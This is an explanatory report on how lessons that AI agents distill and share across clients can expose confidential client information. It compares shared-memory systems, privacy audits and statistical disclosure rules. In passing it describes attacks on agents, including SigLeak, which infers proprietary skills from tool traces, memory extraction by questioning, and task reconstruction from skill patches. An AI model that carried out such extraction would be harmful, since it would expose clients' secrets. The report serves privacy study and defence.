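# Leakage of clients' confidential information through lessons that AI agents distill and share

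## How a shared lesson can expose the client it came from

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps, reading files and web pages, running code, calling other software and checking the results. Businesses use agents for customer service, software development, data analysis and financial work, and a single platform may run agents for dozens of clients at once. A client is the person or organisation that an agent works for and whose confidential information it holds. Many agents also learn from their work by having a model read the record of a finished job and write a few lines of reusable advice for the next one. Researchers call this advice an insight, a skill, a playbook or an experience, and this report uses "lesson" for all of them.

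A lesson from one client's job can help an agent working for another client, so platforms have a reason to share it. Consultants and lawyers have long done something similar, applying what they learned on one engagement to the next without revealing who the earlier client was. But an agent's experience exists as text, which a platform can copy to every other client's agent overnight. Even if the text names nobody, a reader may be able to work out whose job it came from, what that client is doing, or how the client does something it wants to keep private.

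### From one client's task to another client's agent

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of the route a lesson takes. The system serves many users of OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent. It starts by recording the full trajectory of each session: the user's request, every action the agent took, the results and error messages that came back, the user's replies and the final answer. The designers keep all of it because most failures lie in the procedure. If an agent passes an argument in the wrong format or skips a validation step, the mistake can be found only in the intermediate steps, not in the final answer.

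The steps in between also contain whatever the agent read. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) mentions private information on a web page and confidential data in a spreadsheet. At a company, the steps could also contain draft contracts, board papers and passwords.

The next step is distillation, the writing of lessons from trajectories. (In machine learning, the word more often means training a small model to imitate a large one.) SkillClaw groups all its users' sessions by the skill each session drew on. A language model then compares the successes and failures within each group and decides whether to refine the skill, create a new one or change nothing. Some systems add more checks. In the default set-up of *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four trajectories and drafts lessons that recommend a strategy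 or warn against a mistake, along with the situations each one is meant for. A lesson enters the store only if both of the first two models approve it.

The store is shared when agents working for different clients can read it. SkillClaw tests each candidate overnight by running the old and new versions of a skill in idle user environments, on tasks from the day's sessions. The winning versions reach every agent by the next day. This requires no action from users, and they don't see it happen.

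In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) store each lesson with a description of the situation it applies to and a note of where it came from. To retrieve lessons for a new task, the system compares the task with the stored situations using embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together). It then copies the nearest lessons into the agent's prompt. That agent may be working for a client who has never heard of the company whose job produced the lesson.

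A lesson without a situation attached is hard to retrieve and easy to misapply, so designers want the situation spelled out. But the situation is the part most likely to describe the client. Matching by similarity also tends to deliver a lesson to people whose work resembles the source's. These are the client's competitors and suppliers, who probably know more about the client than anyone else on the platform.

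Some designs keep trajectories on the client's side. In FederatedSkill, the client distills its own trajectories and uploads only a "skill patch", which contains files to add or delete, a score for the task and a one-sentence summary. The prompt asks the model to omit task-specific values and IDs. The client doesn't upload source documents such as spreadsheets, but a reader may still be able to infer confidential details from the patch. *Federation over Text* (2026), in which agents pool written insights in a similar way, offers no formal privacy guarantee, though clients can inspect what they send because it is plain text.

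Agents wrote lessons for themselves before anyone pooled them. In *Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), an agent wrote a short reflection after a failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again. It usually kept one to three reflections, all for its own use. In *Voyager* (2023), an agent playing the video game Minecraft built a library of working code that it could reuse in a fresh game world. *ExpeL*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), went from notes on one task to rules that hold across tasks. Its prompt includes the instruction "Do not mention the trials in the rules" to make every rule generally applicable, though the instruction looks like a privacy measure. Stores that span many users followed, mostly in 2025 and 2026. *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, by Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), lists a 2024 forerunner, Memory Sharing, then Collaborative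 Memory in 2025, then SkillClaw and FederatedSkill.

### A chip packager plans a takeover

Imagine a platform that serves 40 companies. One of them packages chips: it takes finished silicon from other firms, mounts it and wires it up so that it can go on a circuit board. The packager is secretly planning to buy a rival, and its agent has been working through the supply contracts involved. Several contain a change-of-control clause, which lets a supplier walk away or renegotiate if the company it supplies gets a new owner. The agent noticed the clauses late, and that cost time. A model distilling the trajectory might write any of these (the company names are invented):

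- "For Orrin's purchase of Delmar, ask suppliers early to waive their change-of-control clauses."
- "When a chip packager is buying a rival, ask suppliers early to waive change-of-control clauses."
- "Check supply contracts for change-of-control clauses before a takeover."

A system can produce shared lessons that name the client, though nobody would defend sharing them. Wang and colleagues tested, for comparison, a store with a single section that everyone could read. They note that it could keep a lesson specific to one user by naming that user in the entry, with a phrase like "when user A is working on". Naming the client is the natural way to record details particular to that client when a store has no private section for them.

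The chip-packager lesson would probably pass sanitisation, meaning the removal or replacement of names, figures and other specific values before sharing. It would also count as anonymised under an old definition from official statistics, given in *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues, 2009), which requires only that a record's direct identifiers be removed. But a recipient, meaning anyone who sees a lesson or its effects, may know that the platform has only one chip packager among its clients, perhaps because the packager's logo is on the platform's website. That recipient would learn from the lesson that the packager is buying a rival and, if the industry is small, may be able to guess which one.

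Everything here turns on background knowledge, the things a recipient already knows and can combine with the lesson. With fifteen chip packagers on the platform, the same sentence would point at none of them in particular. A checker who looks only at the wording therefore cannot tell whether the lesson is safe. (A careful recipient would keep some doubt even with one packager. A law firm on the same platform might have produced the lesson while advising a packager somewhere else.)

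The general lesson about checking supply contracts exposes each client far less than the chip-packager lesson exposes the packager. Suppose an outsider initially gives each of the 40 clients an independent 2% chance of secretly planning a takeover. The chip-packager lesson raises the packager's probability from 2% to near certainty. Even if only a live takeover could have produced the general lesson, it shows just that at least one of the 40 clients is planning one. The chance of that was already 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, so the probability for each client, including the packager, rises to only 0.02 / 0.55, or about 3.6%. The actual rise is smaller still, because advice to look for change-of-control clauses is ordinary in takeover work and could have come from a long-finished deal or from what the model already knew.

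### Five kinds of exposure

Several different things can go wrong when a lesson travels, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about another.

The simplest way a lesson can expose a client is verbatim disclosure, where it contains words or figures copied from the trajectory. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports a study by Chen and colleagues, who sampled 17,022 skills from a collection ten times that size and found leaked credentials in 520 of them, about 3%. Nearly three quarters of the vulnerabilities came from debug logging, in which a script prints a secret while it runs and the agent's software feeds the output back to the model. These were published skills, so the figure doesn't measure how often lessons distilled from clients' work leak secrets, but it shows how easily a secret ends up in a reusable file. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues,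 2026) explains that exchanging text is riskier than exchanging a model's numerical parameters, as earlier collaborative learning systems did, because an attacker has to invert parameters to recover any training data, whereas a readable lesson can disclose a record as it stands.

Source attribution means working out which client a lesson came from. The mention of chip packaging is one clue, and a quirk of style, such as an unusual naming convention in code, might be another. The platform operator also receives the lessons, and it may already know which client each one came from. FederatedSkill's server, for example, keeps a table with one column per client, in which each cell records whether that client handles a given workflow reliably, has a broken skill for it or has none. Keeping trajectories on its own systems therefore protects a client from the operator less than the client might think.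 Attribution alone can be harmless, since few companies would mind a rival knowing that they taught an agent to format dates, but it ties everything else in the lesson to a particular company.

A recipient may also start with a known client and look for facts about it. This can expose the client without tracing a lesson to its source. If the law firm's agent wrote the chip-packager lesson, the source is the law firm, but the company exposed is the packager. Exposure can also build up across lessons that each reveal little, such as one on merger filings for semiconductor firms, one on short-term loans for manufacturers, and one on waivers from suppliers. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a benchmark, AntiSkillBench, that measures the disclosure of attributes separately from the leakage of content. The paper also gives an example in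 which no text leaks. A scheduling assistant remembers a user's medical restriction and proposes an appointment that respects it, and the booking service sees the chosen time.

Some clients want to hide that they use the platform at all, for example because they have promised their customers to keep their designs away from outside software. The recipient in the takeover example already knew that the packager used the platform, so the lesson did not reveal that. But if lessons about chip packaging start to appear in the store a month after rumours that the packager was shopping for AI agents, a reader could reasonably guess that it has become a client, whatever the lessons contain.

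The remaining kind of leak can happen without identifying anyone, because the method is itself the secret. Suppose the packager has found, after years of trial, that a certain order of heating steps halves its defects. A lesson that states the order names nobody and holds for every packager, but it gives competitors what the company spent those years learning. Stating the rule more abstractly can make this leak worse, because a clean rule is easier to use. In *Federated Agent Optimization*, Yang and colleagues expect more abstract lessons to leak less in general, but they acknowledge that an abstract business rule can itself be a trade secret. Hiding a lesson's wording while letting other clients' agents act on it may not be enough either. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) describes SigLeak, an attack on agents whose use firms sell while keeping the agents' skills on their own servers as intellectual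 property. The attack uses only ordinary task requests and infers the skills from visible traces of the agent's work, such as its tool activity and terminal output.

### The comparison with and without the client's work

Any useful lesson teaches its reader something, and part of that will usually be true of the client it came from. Counting all of it as a leak would rule out sharing altogether. A more workable test compares what a recipient could learn about the client from two stores: the shared store with the client's work in it, and the store the platform would have built if the client had never used it and everyone else had worked as before. The leak is how much more the recipient could learn from the first. The second store must exclude all of the client's work, because a takeover might run to dozens of trajectories, and dropping only one would leave the secret in the rest.

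The idea comes from the study of statistical databases. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) wrote that an adversary's ability to harm someone should be essentially the same whether or not that person opts into the dataset. Yang and colleagues adapt this to agents in *Federated Agent Optimization*. One of their two measures of leakage is the success rate of the best attack that uses a client's uploads, minus that of the best attack that uses none. They count an attack as successful when it recovers something close enough to one of the client's private records. This definition suits copied text better than inferences such as a guess about a takeover.

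Dwork gives the example of a study that finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary, a smoker who took part, sees her insurance premiums rise when the finding comes out. Her premiums would have risen even if she had stayed out of the study, so she was harmed by the finding and not by taking part. The same applies to the packager if the platform would have learned from the other 39 companies' jobs that supply contracts tend to contain change-of-control clauses. A reader may conclude, perhaps correctly, that the packager's contracts contain them too. The packager may dislike this, but staying off the platform would not have prevented it. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues suggest a way to recognise such cases: replacing "smoker" with "non-smoker" changes the prediction, which shows that it depends on the category and not on the individual patient.

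Dalenius had proposed a stricter standard in 1977. As Dwork and Naor (2010) restate it in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without access. This standard compares what someone can learn with and without the published results, regardless of whether the individual took part. By that standard, the smoking study violates Mary's privacy. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection to before-and-after comparisons in general, because they count even learning a general fact, such as the link between smoking and cancer, as a violation.

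The ideal is also unattainable. Dwork and Naor ask the reader to suppose that a person's exact height is a secret and that a database gives average heights by nationality. Someone who knows only that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height, whether or not she is in it. Their proof generalises this example by using something the release teaches, which nobody could have guessed beforehand, as a key to encrypt a secret about someone. The adversary gets the encrypted secret as a hint but can't read it until the release supplies the key. A hint like this exists for any useful release, so no useful release can meet the ideal. Dwork and Naor admit that their adversary is arguably contrived, and they don't conclude that people should give up on limiting disclosure. For lessons, an equivalent hint might be "the packager's contracts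 have the usual weakness", which means little until a shared lesson describes that weakness.

Under the with-and-without test, that case does not count as a leak, provided that other clients' work would have produced the lesson anyway. If the advice about supply contracts came from the packager's job alone, the store would lack it without the packager, so its presence is a trace of the packager, even though hardly any reader could use that trace. The lesson about the order of the heating steps is as general a truth as the one about tobacco, but it fails this condition outright because nobody else on the platform knows it.

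People who accept the comparison can still disagree about what a platform must do before it shares anything. Some think a lesson is safe once it states a general rule and leaves out the client's names, figures and particular circumstances. Others don't trust wording and consider a lesson safe only when the work of some minimum number of clients supports it. A stricter position requires differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one client's work can change the probability that the store ends up with any particular contents. Still others think a lesson should stay with the client whose work produced it, however harmless it looks, unless that client agrees to share it.

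## The view that abstracted lessons are safe to share

A lesson is useful to another client only if it still works without the details of the original job. Several designers of shared stores base their case for privacy on this. They argue that procedures transfer between clients while private values don't, and that a language model instructed to generalise can separate the two. In *Federated Agent Optimization*, Yang and colleagues describe a client as sharing its experience "as a pattern and not as a case". One rule in their running example is that an agent checking an applicant's details must not tell the applicant which field failed. Another company can follow that rule without learning anything about the applicants whose cases led to it.

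On this view, removing a client's details from a lesson both protects the client and makes the lesson more useful to others. In an example from FederatedSkill, in which clients upload edits to a skill library, three clients' agents were building production plans in spreadsheets. One task gave the opening backlog and the first week's demand as a single figure, 598.24, of which 98.24 was demand. An agent that had learned only from its own jobs entered the whole figure as backlog and then added the demand again. Another agent, running the same model, passed because a different client had contributed a rule to subtract the demand first. That client had written the rule for "Week 4", the week in its own task. Two rounds later it changed this to "first period", which removed the client's detail and made the rule fit any plan.

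Details left in shared lessons can cause later tasks to fail. In the same experiment, one client's library picked up another client's table of field names for retail categories, departments, assets and schools. When the next task concerned data-centre hardware, the agent fell back on generic names from the table and failed. A client without the table read the right names from the task and passed. So a platform has a reason to remove particulars even apart from confidentiality. But the table had spread anyway, and anyone reading it could tell what lines of work the earlier tasks came from.

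Supporters can also argue that the alternatives have drawbacks. SkillClaw collects users' full trajectories, which expose far more than a few lines of advice, and a platform that shares nothing leaves clients to repeat one another's mistakes. Yang and colleagues make the strongest claim for abstraction in the FederatedSkill paper, where they say the design preserves privacy "by construction" because only distilled edits leave the client. The designers of similar systems are more cautious.

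### Four ways to separate the lesson from the client

In ShareMem, Hu and colleagues give each user an agent with two kinds of memory: preferences, which record what the user wants, and experiences, which record how to do a kind of task and which preferences to look up while doing it. Only experiences can reach the shared pool. After a job, a model compares the new evidence with up to five of the user's similar experiences and decides whether to add, replace or remove one. If it changes anything, a second model call decides whether and how to update the shared pool. In both steps, the model is instructed to replace every value from the source user or task with a named slot.

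A shared experience about ordering drinks might therefore have a slot for temperature. When another user's agent retrieves the experience, it searches that user's preferences and finds, say, "extra ice". The system lets each agent search only its own user's preferences.

Slots work well for values but less well for the situation in which a lesson applies. ShareMem's prompts call for one recognisable trigger per experience and forbid entries meant to cover a whole service domain. In the takeover example, slots would remove the names Orrin and Delmar. But "when a chip packager is buying a rival" is a trigger, so these instructions favour keeping it.

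FederatedSkill relies on the client's own model to select what is general enough to send to the server. In a single call, the model reads a shortened record of the job (the opening step and the most recent ones), the current skill library and the result, and writes a patch. The server then builds a separate library for each client, taking from the other clients' patches whatever suits that client's model and software. People can read a patch before it is sent, but the system has no automatic check for private content.

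*FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check. Clients improve one shared document of named rules by each proposing a few edits, with a summary of the failures that prompted them. A model called the sanitiser replaces names, file paths, table names and other identifying values with labelled placeholders such as {ENTITY} and {PATH}. An auditor then compares the result with a fixed list of private values, which a model drew up earlier from the client's training data. If the result contains any of these values, the edits go back to the sanitiser.

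In a question-answering test, 81% of submissions passed the audit at the first attempt, compared with 33% when Lan and colleagues switched the sanitiser off. The sanitiser helps a lot, but about one submission in five still contained something on the list after a model had tried to remove it. The audit blocks those submissions but can't catch a value that nobody listed, and the prompt for compiling the list specifies a short, precise one because every entry is a ground for rejection.

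The remaining system, MIXUA, comes from Wang and colleagues and starts from a rule about who may read each lesson. A reader here is a pair, one user working with one agent. For a lesson *e*, G(*e*) is the set of pairs for which the lesson is valid, and D(*e*) is the set it can reach without exposing the user it came from. The lesson's audience, Aud(*e*), must lie inside both:

Aud(*e*) ⊆ G(*e*) ∩ D(*e*)

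A workaround for a bug in a public software library is valid for everyone and exposes nobody, so everyone may read it. A user's preferred date format is valid only for that user. A user's identity must stay with that user even if it would help someone else's agent. The rule is hard to fault, but somebody has to work out D(*e*), which for a business secret requires knowing what the client's competitors don't know.

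MIXUA approximates D(*e*) by sorting the evidence before writing lessons. A model called the splitter divides each trajectory into a reusable stream, for lessons about the task, and a protected stream about the user. Two writers then work in isolation, one on each stream. The writer that reads the protected stream can add entries only to memory for that same user, with either one agent or all of them. The other writer can also add to memory for everyone who uses a particular agent, or for everyone on the platform. A writer therefore can't expose a protected detail to other users by choosing the wrong memory. But the isolation doesn't help if the splitter puts a detail in the wrong stream.

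The splitter did well in one run. An agent working on a programming puzzle opened a passport-renewal worksheet that the researchers had planted in its workspace, which put the holder's personal details, including an address and a date of birth, in the record of the job. The splitter put the insight about the algorithm in the reusable stream and a note about the worksheet, without any of its values, in the protected one. None of the twelve planted values reached a stored lesson, and two lessons about the puzzle reached other users.

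### How much sharing helps

Wang and colleagues tested MIXUA on CrossLearnBench, a benchmark they assembled from seven existing sets of programming, spreadsheet and computer-use tasks. With five users and seven agents, the different versions of MIXUA raised the share of tasks passed by 13 to 16 percentage points over agents with no memory. Giving each user a private memory raised it by 8.8 points, so sharing added roughly 4 to 7.5 points.

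Most attempts after the opening round also repeated a task that some pair had already tried, which inflates the apparent benefit of any memory. A separate test drew tasks at random from a pool of 546. On tasks that nobody had attempted before, MIXUA still gained 10.1 points over no memory, compared with 5.5 for a single store shared by everyone and 2.5 for memory private to each pair. Agents evidently learned more from strangers' work than the answers to particular tasks.

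ShareMem's gains were smaller, but Hu and colleagues measured them against a more demanding baseline, the memory each user already had. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded tasks on real websites, sharing raised the percentage of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 points across four models. The researchers divided the data among 20 simulated users so that one user held all the training examples for a website and a different user, who needed help, faced the test tasks there. When they spread the examples so that almost every user already had experience of the relevant site, the gain disappeared (−0.13 points). Sharing helps most when the recipient lacks the experience and someone else has it. This is awkward for confidentiality because the source of a lesson is easier to guess when few clients could have taught it.

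Hu and colleagues also tested the claim that private values don't transfer. They gave agents other users' preferences as well as their experiences, labelled whose they were, and told the agents to treat them only as hints. On both benchmarks that included preferences, all four models performed worse on average than with shared experiences alone. One agent ordered a milk tea hot because another user had once done so, although its own user's memory specified extra ice. So a platform loses little usefulness by keeping such values private. However, Hu and colleagues report no test of whether the slots keep a source's details out of the shared pool, and they say a real deployment should have appropriate consent and safeguards.

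Sharing also improved performance in the other two systems, so a platform that refused to share would lose a real benefit. With three identical clients, FederatedSkill raised the average success rate from 37.4% to 45.8%. With ten clients, FedSkillGit beat clients learning separately by 1.6 to 10.1 points, and by 4.3 points on average.

### What FederatedSkill's patches revealed

Yang and colleagues audited their own system, using a run with three clients that all had the same model. They assumed an adversary, either the server or another client, that follows the rules and never sees the trajectories, but tries to learn what it can from the patches it receives.

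The audit covered six families of tasks, with three clients and three rounds in each, for a total of 54 cases. In each case a language model read the full trajectory, listed the specific entities in it, such as people's names, file paths and prices, and labelled each one sensitive, task-necessary or neutral. It labelled 1,123 entities sensitive. The researchers measured what share of these a given text revealed. An entity counted as revealed if it appeared word for word, or if two language models from different providers both judged that the text revealed it.

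| Text given to the adversary | Sensitive entities revealed |
|---|---|
| Plain summary of the trajectory | 52.0% |
| Public description of the task | 22.53% |
| Patch that the client sends | 5.08% |
| Cumulative library after the last round | 3.12% |
| Merged patch that the server sends back | 0.09% |
| Patch from an unrelated family of tasks | 0.09% |

The best evidence in the audit is the difference between what the summary and the patch revealed. Both came from a model condensing the same trajectories, but only the patch-writing model was told to leave out particulars, and its patches revealed about a tenth as much. Shortening a record therefore doesn't protect it much unless the model is also told what to omit.

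The public description revealed 22.53% of the "sensitive" entities, so about 250 of them weren't secret to begin with, and roughly 870 were. The patches revealed 57 entities, so they leaked between zero and 6.6% of the secret ones, depending on how many of the 57 the public description also revealed.

Yang and colleagues stress that merged patches revealed 0.09% of the entities, which is one out of 1,123 and no more than an unrelated patch revealed. But a working agent reads its whole library, and the cumulative library contained 3.12% of the entities, or about 35. Some of those may have been in the library of the client they came from, where they expose nobody, and the audit doesn't separate them from entities that had reached someone else.

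Leakage also varied by type of entity. The patches revealed no file names, bank account numbers, dates or prices, whereas the plain summaries revealed 80% to 100% of them. The patches mostly leaked identifiers internal to a task and fixed constants, revealing 12.1% of these. Yang and colleagues consider them less critical. They surely are for a benchmark spreadsheet, but a client's fixed constants, such as a packager's oven temperature, could be confidential.

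The larger problem is that the audit excluded entities labelled task-necessary, meaning vocabulary that a skill needs in order to be general, such as "inventory". This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid counting ordinary words as leaks. But every phrase in the chip-packager lesson could pass as task-necessary, so the audit could give a score of zero to a patch that reveals the takeover.

The benchmark contained no real personal data, so Yang and colleagues also planted six "canaries", made-up secrets whose reappearance would prove a leak: two people's names, an employee number, a number in the format of a US social security number, an internal email address and a confidential project code. They inserted each one into the prompt, the agent's reasoning and a tool's output in nine trajectories. None of the 54 checks found a canary in a patch. Even if the checks were independent, which they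 weren't quite, a true leakage rate of 5% would produce that result about one time in sixteen. The canaries were also easy to leave out because the tasks didn't depend on them, whereas the lessons an agent draws from a week's work on a takeover depend on the details of that takeover.

The last test comes closer to that problem. An adversary model received a patch and tried to reconstruct the description of the task behind it. The researchers scored the attempt by comparing embeddings of the reconstructed and true descriptions. Reconstructions scored 0.532 on average from the task's own patch, 0.357 from an unrelated family's patch, and 0.799 from a plain summary. Yang and colleagues conclude that a patch gives "minimally more information" about the task than an unrelated one.

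The paper's numbers don't support this. The patch's score lies about 40% of the way from the unrelated patch to the summary. That is much more than a minimal difference, although it doesn't mean that the adversary recovered 40% of the task, because similarity scores don't measure information on an even scale. Some of the rise probably comes from the patch revealing only the general kind of task. The paper doesn't report a comparison with a patch from a different task in the same family, which would have been useful.

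Still, a client may want to hide the kind of task itself. One patch printed in the paper begins with a line describing its purpose, which is to fill in templates for Hancom Office, a Korean office suite. An agent needs that line to know when to use the skill. The line is harmless in this case, but a skill for valuing takeover targets would need a similar one, which could reveal that a client is considering a takeover.

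### Planted facts and house style

Wang and colleagues tested privacy with invented users. Each user had nine items of identifying information, such as a birth date and a social security number, and fourteen further facts on subjects such as health, politics and web searches. The researchers used one real respondent's answers to a 2014 Pew survey to decide which of the fourteen a user considered private. They then put the information in ordinary-looking files in the agents' workspaces, such as a half-completed loan application, and checked whether it reached memory where it should never appear.

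MIXUA almost never leaked confidential information. The researchers made about 18,000 checks on each of its four versions and found four leaks, all in one version, which gave that version a leak rate of 0.02%. In smaller runs with more users, they found three leaks in 57,913 checks with 20 users and none in 268,215 checks with 100 users.

These rates make the system look somewhat safer than it is, because agents opened a planted file in only 11% to 26% of attempts in the main test. Most of the planted facts probably never entered a trajectory, so they had no chance to leak. Counting only the facts that an agent had seen would give a higher rate, though four leaks would still be few. The checks looked for exact matches, and only a random fifth of them also used a language model to look for paraphrases. No one tested whether an attacker could extract an agent's memory by questioning it. Lin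 and colleagues report that this method has extracted private interactions from other systems.

The same experiments also tracked users' preferences for the document an agent writes at the end of a task, which are closer to a company's way of working. These preferences covered the file name, section order, date format and a kind of formatting to avoid. Depending on the version of MIXUA, between 0.9% and 4.8% of checks found one user's preference in another user's memory. That is at least 40 times the highest rate for planted facts. One likely reason is that every agent read the preferences in its instructions in the opening round but had to find the planted files by chance. A few matches may also be coincidences, since there were only three options for the formatting to avoid among five users.

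Even a trivial file name can identify a client. If a shared lesson tells agents to save their notes as "session-digest.md", anyone who has received documents from the client it came from may recognise whose lesson it is. Separating the streams reduced this kind of leak, but the rate was still 26.3% when Wang and colleagues fed the protected stream into a store that all users of an agent could read. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026), which tested skills that imitate particular characters, suggests why the remaining leaks are hard to remove. In its tests, stronger sanitising reduced leakage without eliminating it, and suppressed traits written in the skill more consistently than traits that showed in the agent's answers.

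Despite the low rates they report, Wang and colleagues write that a real system would need users' consent, access control and a privacy review.

### Secrets that look like lessons

All four systems look for private material in particulars: names, numbers, paths and personal habits. These don't include a secret method. MIXUA instructs its splitter to put the "transferable technical lesson" in the reusable stream and to keep exact commands, error messages and versions. The protected stream is for facts about the user rather than the task, such as an employer, a team or a project. MIXUA also instructs the writers to put facts about a single task in the memory that everyone reads.

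This makes sense for programming benchmarks, where most lessons concern public software. The packager's order of heating steps is also a transferable technical lesson. Under Wang and colleagues' own rule, only the packager should receive it, because D(*e*) contains nobody else. But under their instructions, it would go to everyone unless the splitter recognised it as a trade secret. They acknowledge that their model also can't represent a project secret that belongs to a team, because it assigns each private fact to a single user.

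The form of a lesson can affect how much it reveals. In *Federated Agent Optimization*, Yang and colleagues distinguish a short insight from a skill, which sets out a procedure that another agent can carry out with its own tools. A skill is more directly usable, but according to the paper it also "discloses more of the sender's business process". Platforms that want to gain more from sharing therefore have a reason to prefer skills, even though skills reveal more.

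Filters also check only what each text contains, but a reader can combine that text with everything else in the store. Lan and colleagues write, "Privacy is enforced on the payload, not against inference." Neither the sanitiser nor the audit limits what someone could work out from the sequence of accepted edits. The server also receives each client's sanitised edits separately, before merging them. Lan and colleagues recommend adding a method such as differential privacy to the two filters when a client needs a formal guarantee. FederatedSkill's protection rests on tests, not on a mathematical guarantee, and Yang and colleagues similarly warn that organisations might trust it too much with highly sensitive data.

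## The view that a lesson is safe once enough clients support it

As the chip-packager lesson showed, the same sentence can be safe or unsafe depending on how many clients' work it could have come from. A platform could therefore count clients instead of judging wording, and publish a lesson only when the work of several independent clients supports it.

Requiring a minimum number of clients would also block the packager's order of heating steps, because only one client's work supports it. Filters on wording are likely to miss it. If three unrelated packagers had each discovered the same order, the first would have much less to lose from its publication.

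The idea comes from statistical offices, which collect confidential figures from businesses and publish totals that those businesses' competitors can read. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) defines disclosure as learning something new about a person or organisation from released data. Preventing all disclosure in that literal sense is close to the ideal that Dwork and Naor proved unattainable. The rules for business tables aim only to stop readers from working out what any one firm reported. This matters to the offices because a firm that finds its figures exposed may refuse to answer the next survey or may answer it wrongly.

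### Three rules for business totals

*Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the handbook, starts with the example of a region that has only one mining company. If the office publishes the region's mining turnover, a rival learns that company's turnover. With two companies in the region, each can subtract its own figure from the total and get the other's. The minimum-count rule therefore hides any total with fewer than a set number of contributors, usually three.

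According to the chapter, there is little point in a higher minimum, even though contributors could pool what they know. Suppose 99 of the 100 firms behind a total are listed on the stock market and publish their figures anyway. Anyone can then work out the hundredth firm's figure, but an office could hardly guard against this by hiding every total with fewer than 101 contributors.

A count also misses the case of one giant and fifty tiny firms. If the giant accounts for 99% of the turnover, the total is a close estimate of its figure. A dominance rule deals with this by hiding a total when the largest *n* contributors make up more than *k*% of it. The *p*% rule instead asks how closely one contributor could estimate another's figure. If *X* is the total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest contributions, the office hides the total when

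*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

Suppose five firms contribute 60, 30, 5, 3 and 2, for a total of 100. The total passes a minimum count of five and a dominance rule that allows the largest firm up to 75%. But the second-largest firm can subtract its own 30 from 100 and learn that the largest firm reported at most 70, which is only 10 more than the true 60. Under a 20% rule, that margin must be at least 12 (20% of 60), so the total is withheld. The rule considers only the second-largest firm because no other firm could get as close by subtracting its own figure.

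The chapter recommends the *p*% rule over a dominance rule for the top two firms because the *p*% rule measures the margin against the figure at risk rather than the whole total. It also states that offices must keep the value of *p* secret, because a firm could use it to narrow its estimate of another firm's contribution. A firm that contributed 30 to a published total of 100 knows that no other firm contributed more than 70. If it also knew that the total had passed a 20% rule, it could lower that limit to 70 / 1.2, or about 58.

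Offices allow exceptions. A firm can sign a waiver that permits publication despite the risk, and the office then applies the rule to the largest firm that hasn't signed one. In foreign-trade statistics, only firms that ask for protection get it, because the standard rules would hide a very large proportion of those detailed tables. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) also lets producers develop different solutions for different datasets.

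### Why hiding one figure is not enough

Hiding a risky figure fails if readers can recover it from the figures around it. The table below gives invented revenues for two industries in three regions, with totals taken from an example in *Magnitude tabular data*.

| | Packaging | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Centre | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| South | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 16 |

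If the 5 for packaging in the North comes from a single firm and the office blanks out only that figure, a reader can recover it by subtracting the 2 for testing from the North's total of 7. Blanking out the 2 as well doesn't help, because the reader can still subtract the other packaging figures from that column's total (9 − 1 − 3 = 5).

The office has to hide all four figures for the North and Centre. A reader can then work out that the two hidden packaging figures add up to 6, and that the Centre's is between 0 and 3 because the Centre's total is 3. So the North's packaging revenue is between 3 and 6. Statisticians call the three additional blanks complementary, or secondary, suppression. But if one firm accounts for all the testing in the North, it knows the hidden 2 and can subtract it from the North's total of 7 to get the exact packaging revenue.

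Complementary suppression removes some detail. The chapter reports tests on synthetic business data in which the better of two algorithms blanked out another 4% to 11% of the cells in two-dimensional tables to protect the sensitive ones. Those extra cells added at most about 2% to the value suppressed, so readers lost little of the overall picture. A store of lessons might lose more, because Hu and colleagues found that sharing helped most when few other users had the relevant experience, and a minimum count removes the lessons that few users support.

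The same subtraction works on a store that shows how many clients support each lesson. If a lesson for manufacturers has twelve supporters and the version for carmakers has eleven, the twelfth is a manufacturer outside the car industry. This is revealed even if the store withholds the version for that firm's industry. The simplest precaution is not to publish the counts.

### k-anonymity

Offices also release records about individual people, for which the best-known minimum is *k*-anonymity. A set of records is *k*-anonymous if each record matches at least *k* − 1 others on all attributes an outsider could already know. The computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced *k*-anonymity in 1998 to stop people from identifying records by linking them to another source. Sweeney had obtained Massachusetts state employees' medical records without names and matched them to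 a public voter list by postcode, date of birth and sex. One of the records belonged to the state's governor. To make such a file *k*-anonymous, its publisher replaces exact values with broader ones, such as a date of birth with only the year, and drops records that still match too few others.

*k*-anonymity requires that a record could belong to any of at least *k* people, while a support rule requires that a minimum number of clients actually support a lesson. With fifteen packagers on the platform, a lesson about heating steps could have come from any of them, so it satisfies the idea behind *k*-anonymity with *k* = 15. Sharing it would still reveal the secret to the other fourteen. A support rule would block the lesson because only one packager knows the method. Neither rule helps much if every member of the group shares the same secret, as critics of *k*-anonymity later pointed out.

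### What counts as support for a lesson

Applying these rules to lessons requires judgement about what to count. A takeover might fill thirty trajectories that all show someone should have asked suppliers for waivers sooner, but the evidence comes from one client. Counting trajectories, or models that approve a lesson, would let a busy client reach the minimum alone. Lin and colleagues draw a similar distinction for differential privacy, where a guarantee for a single record weakens when one fact about a person affects many records.

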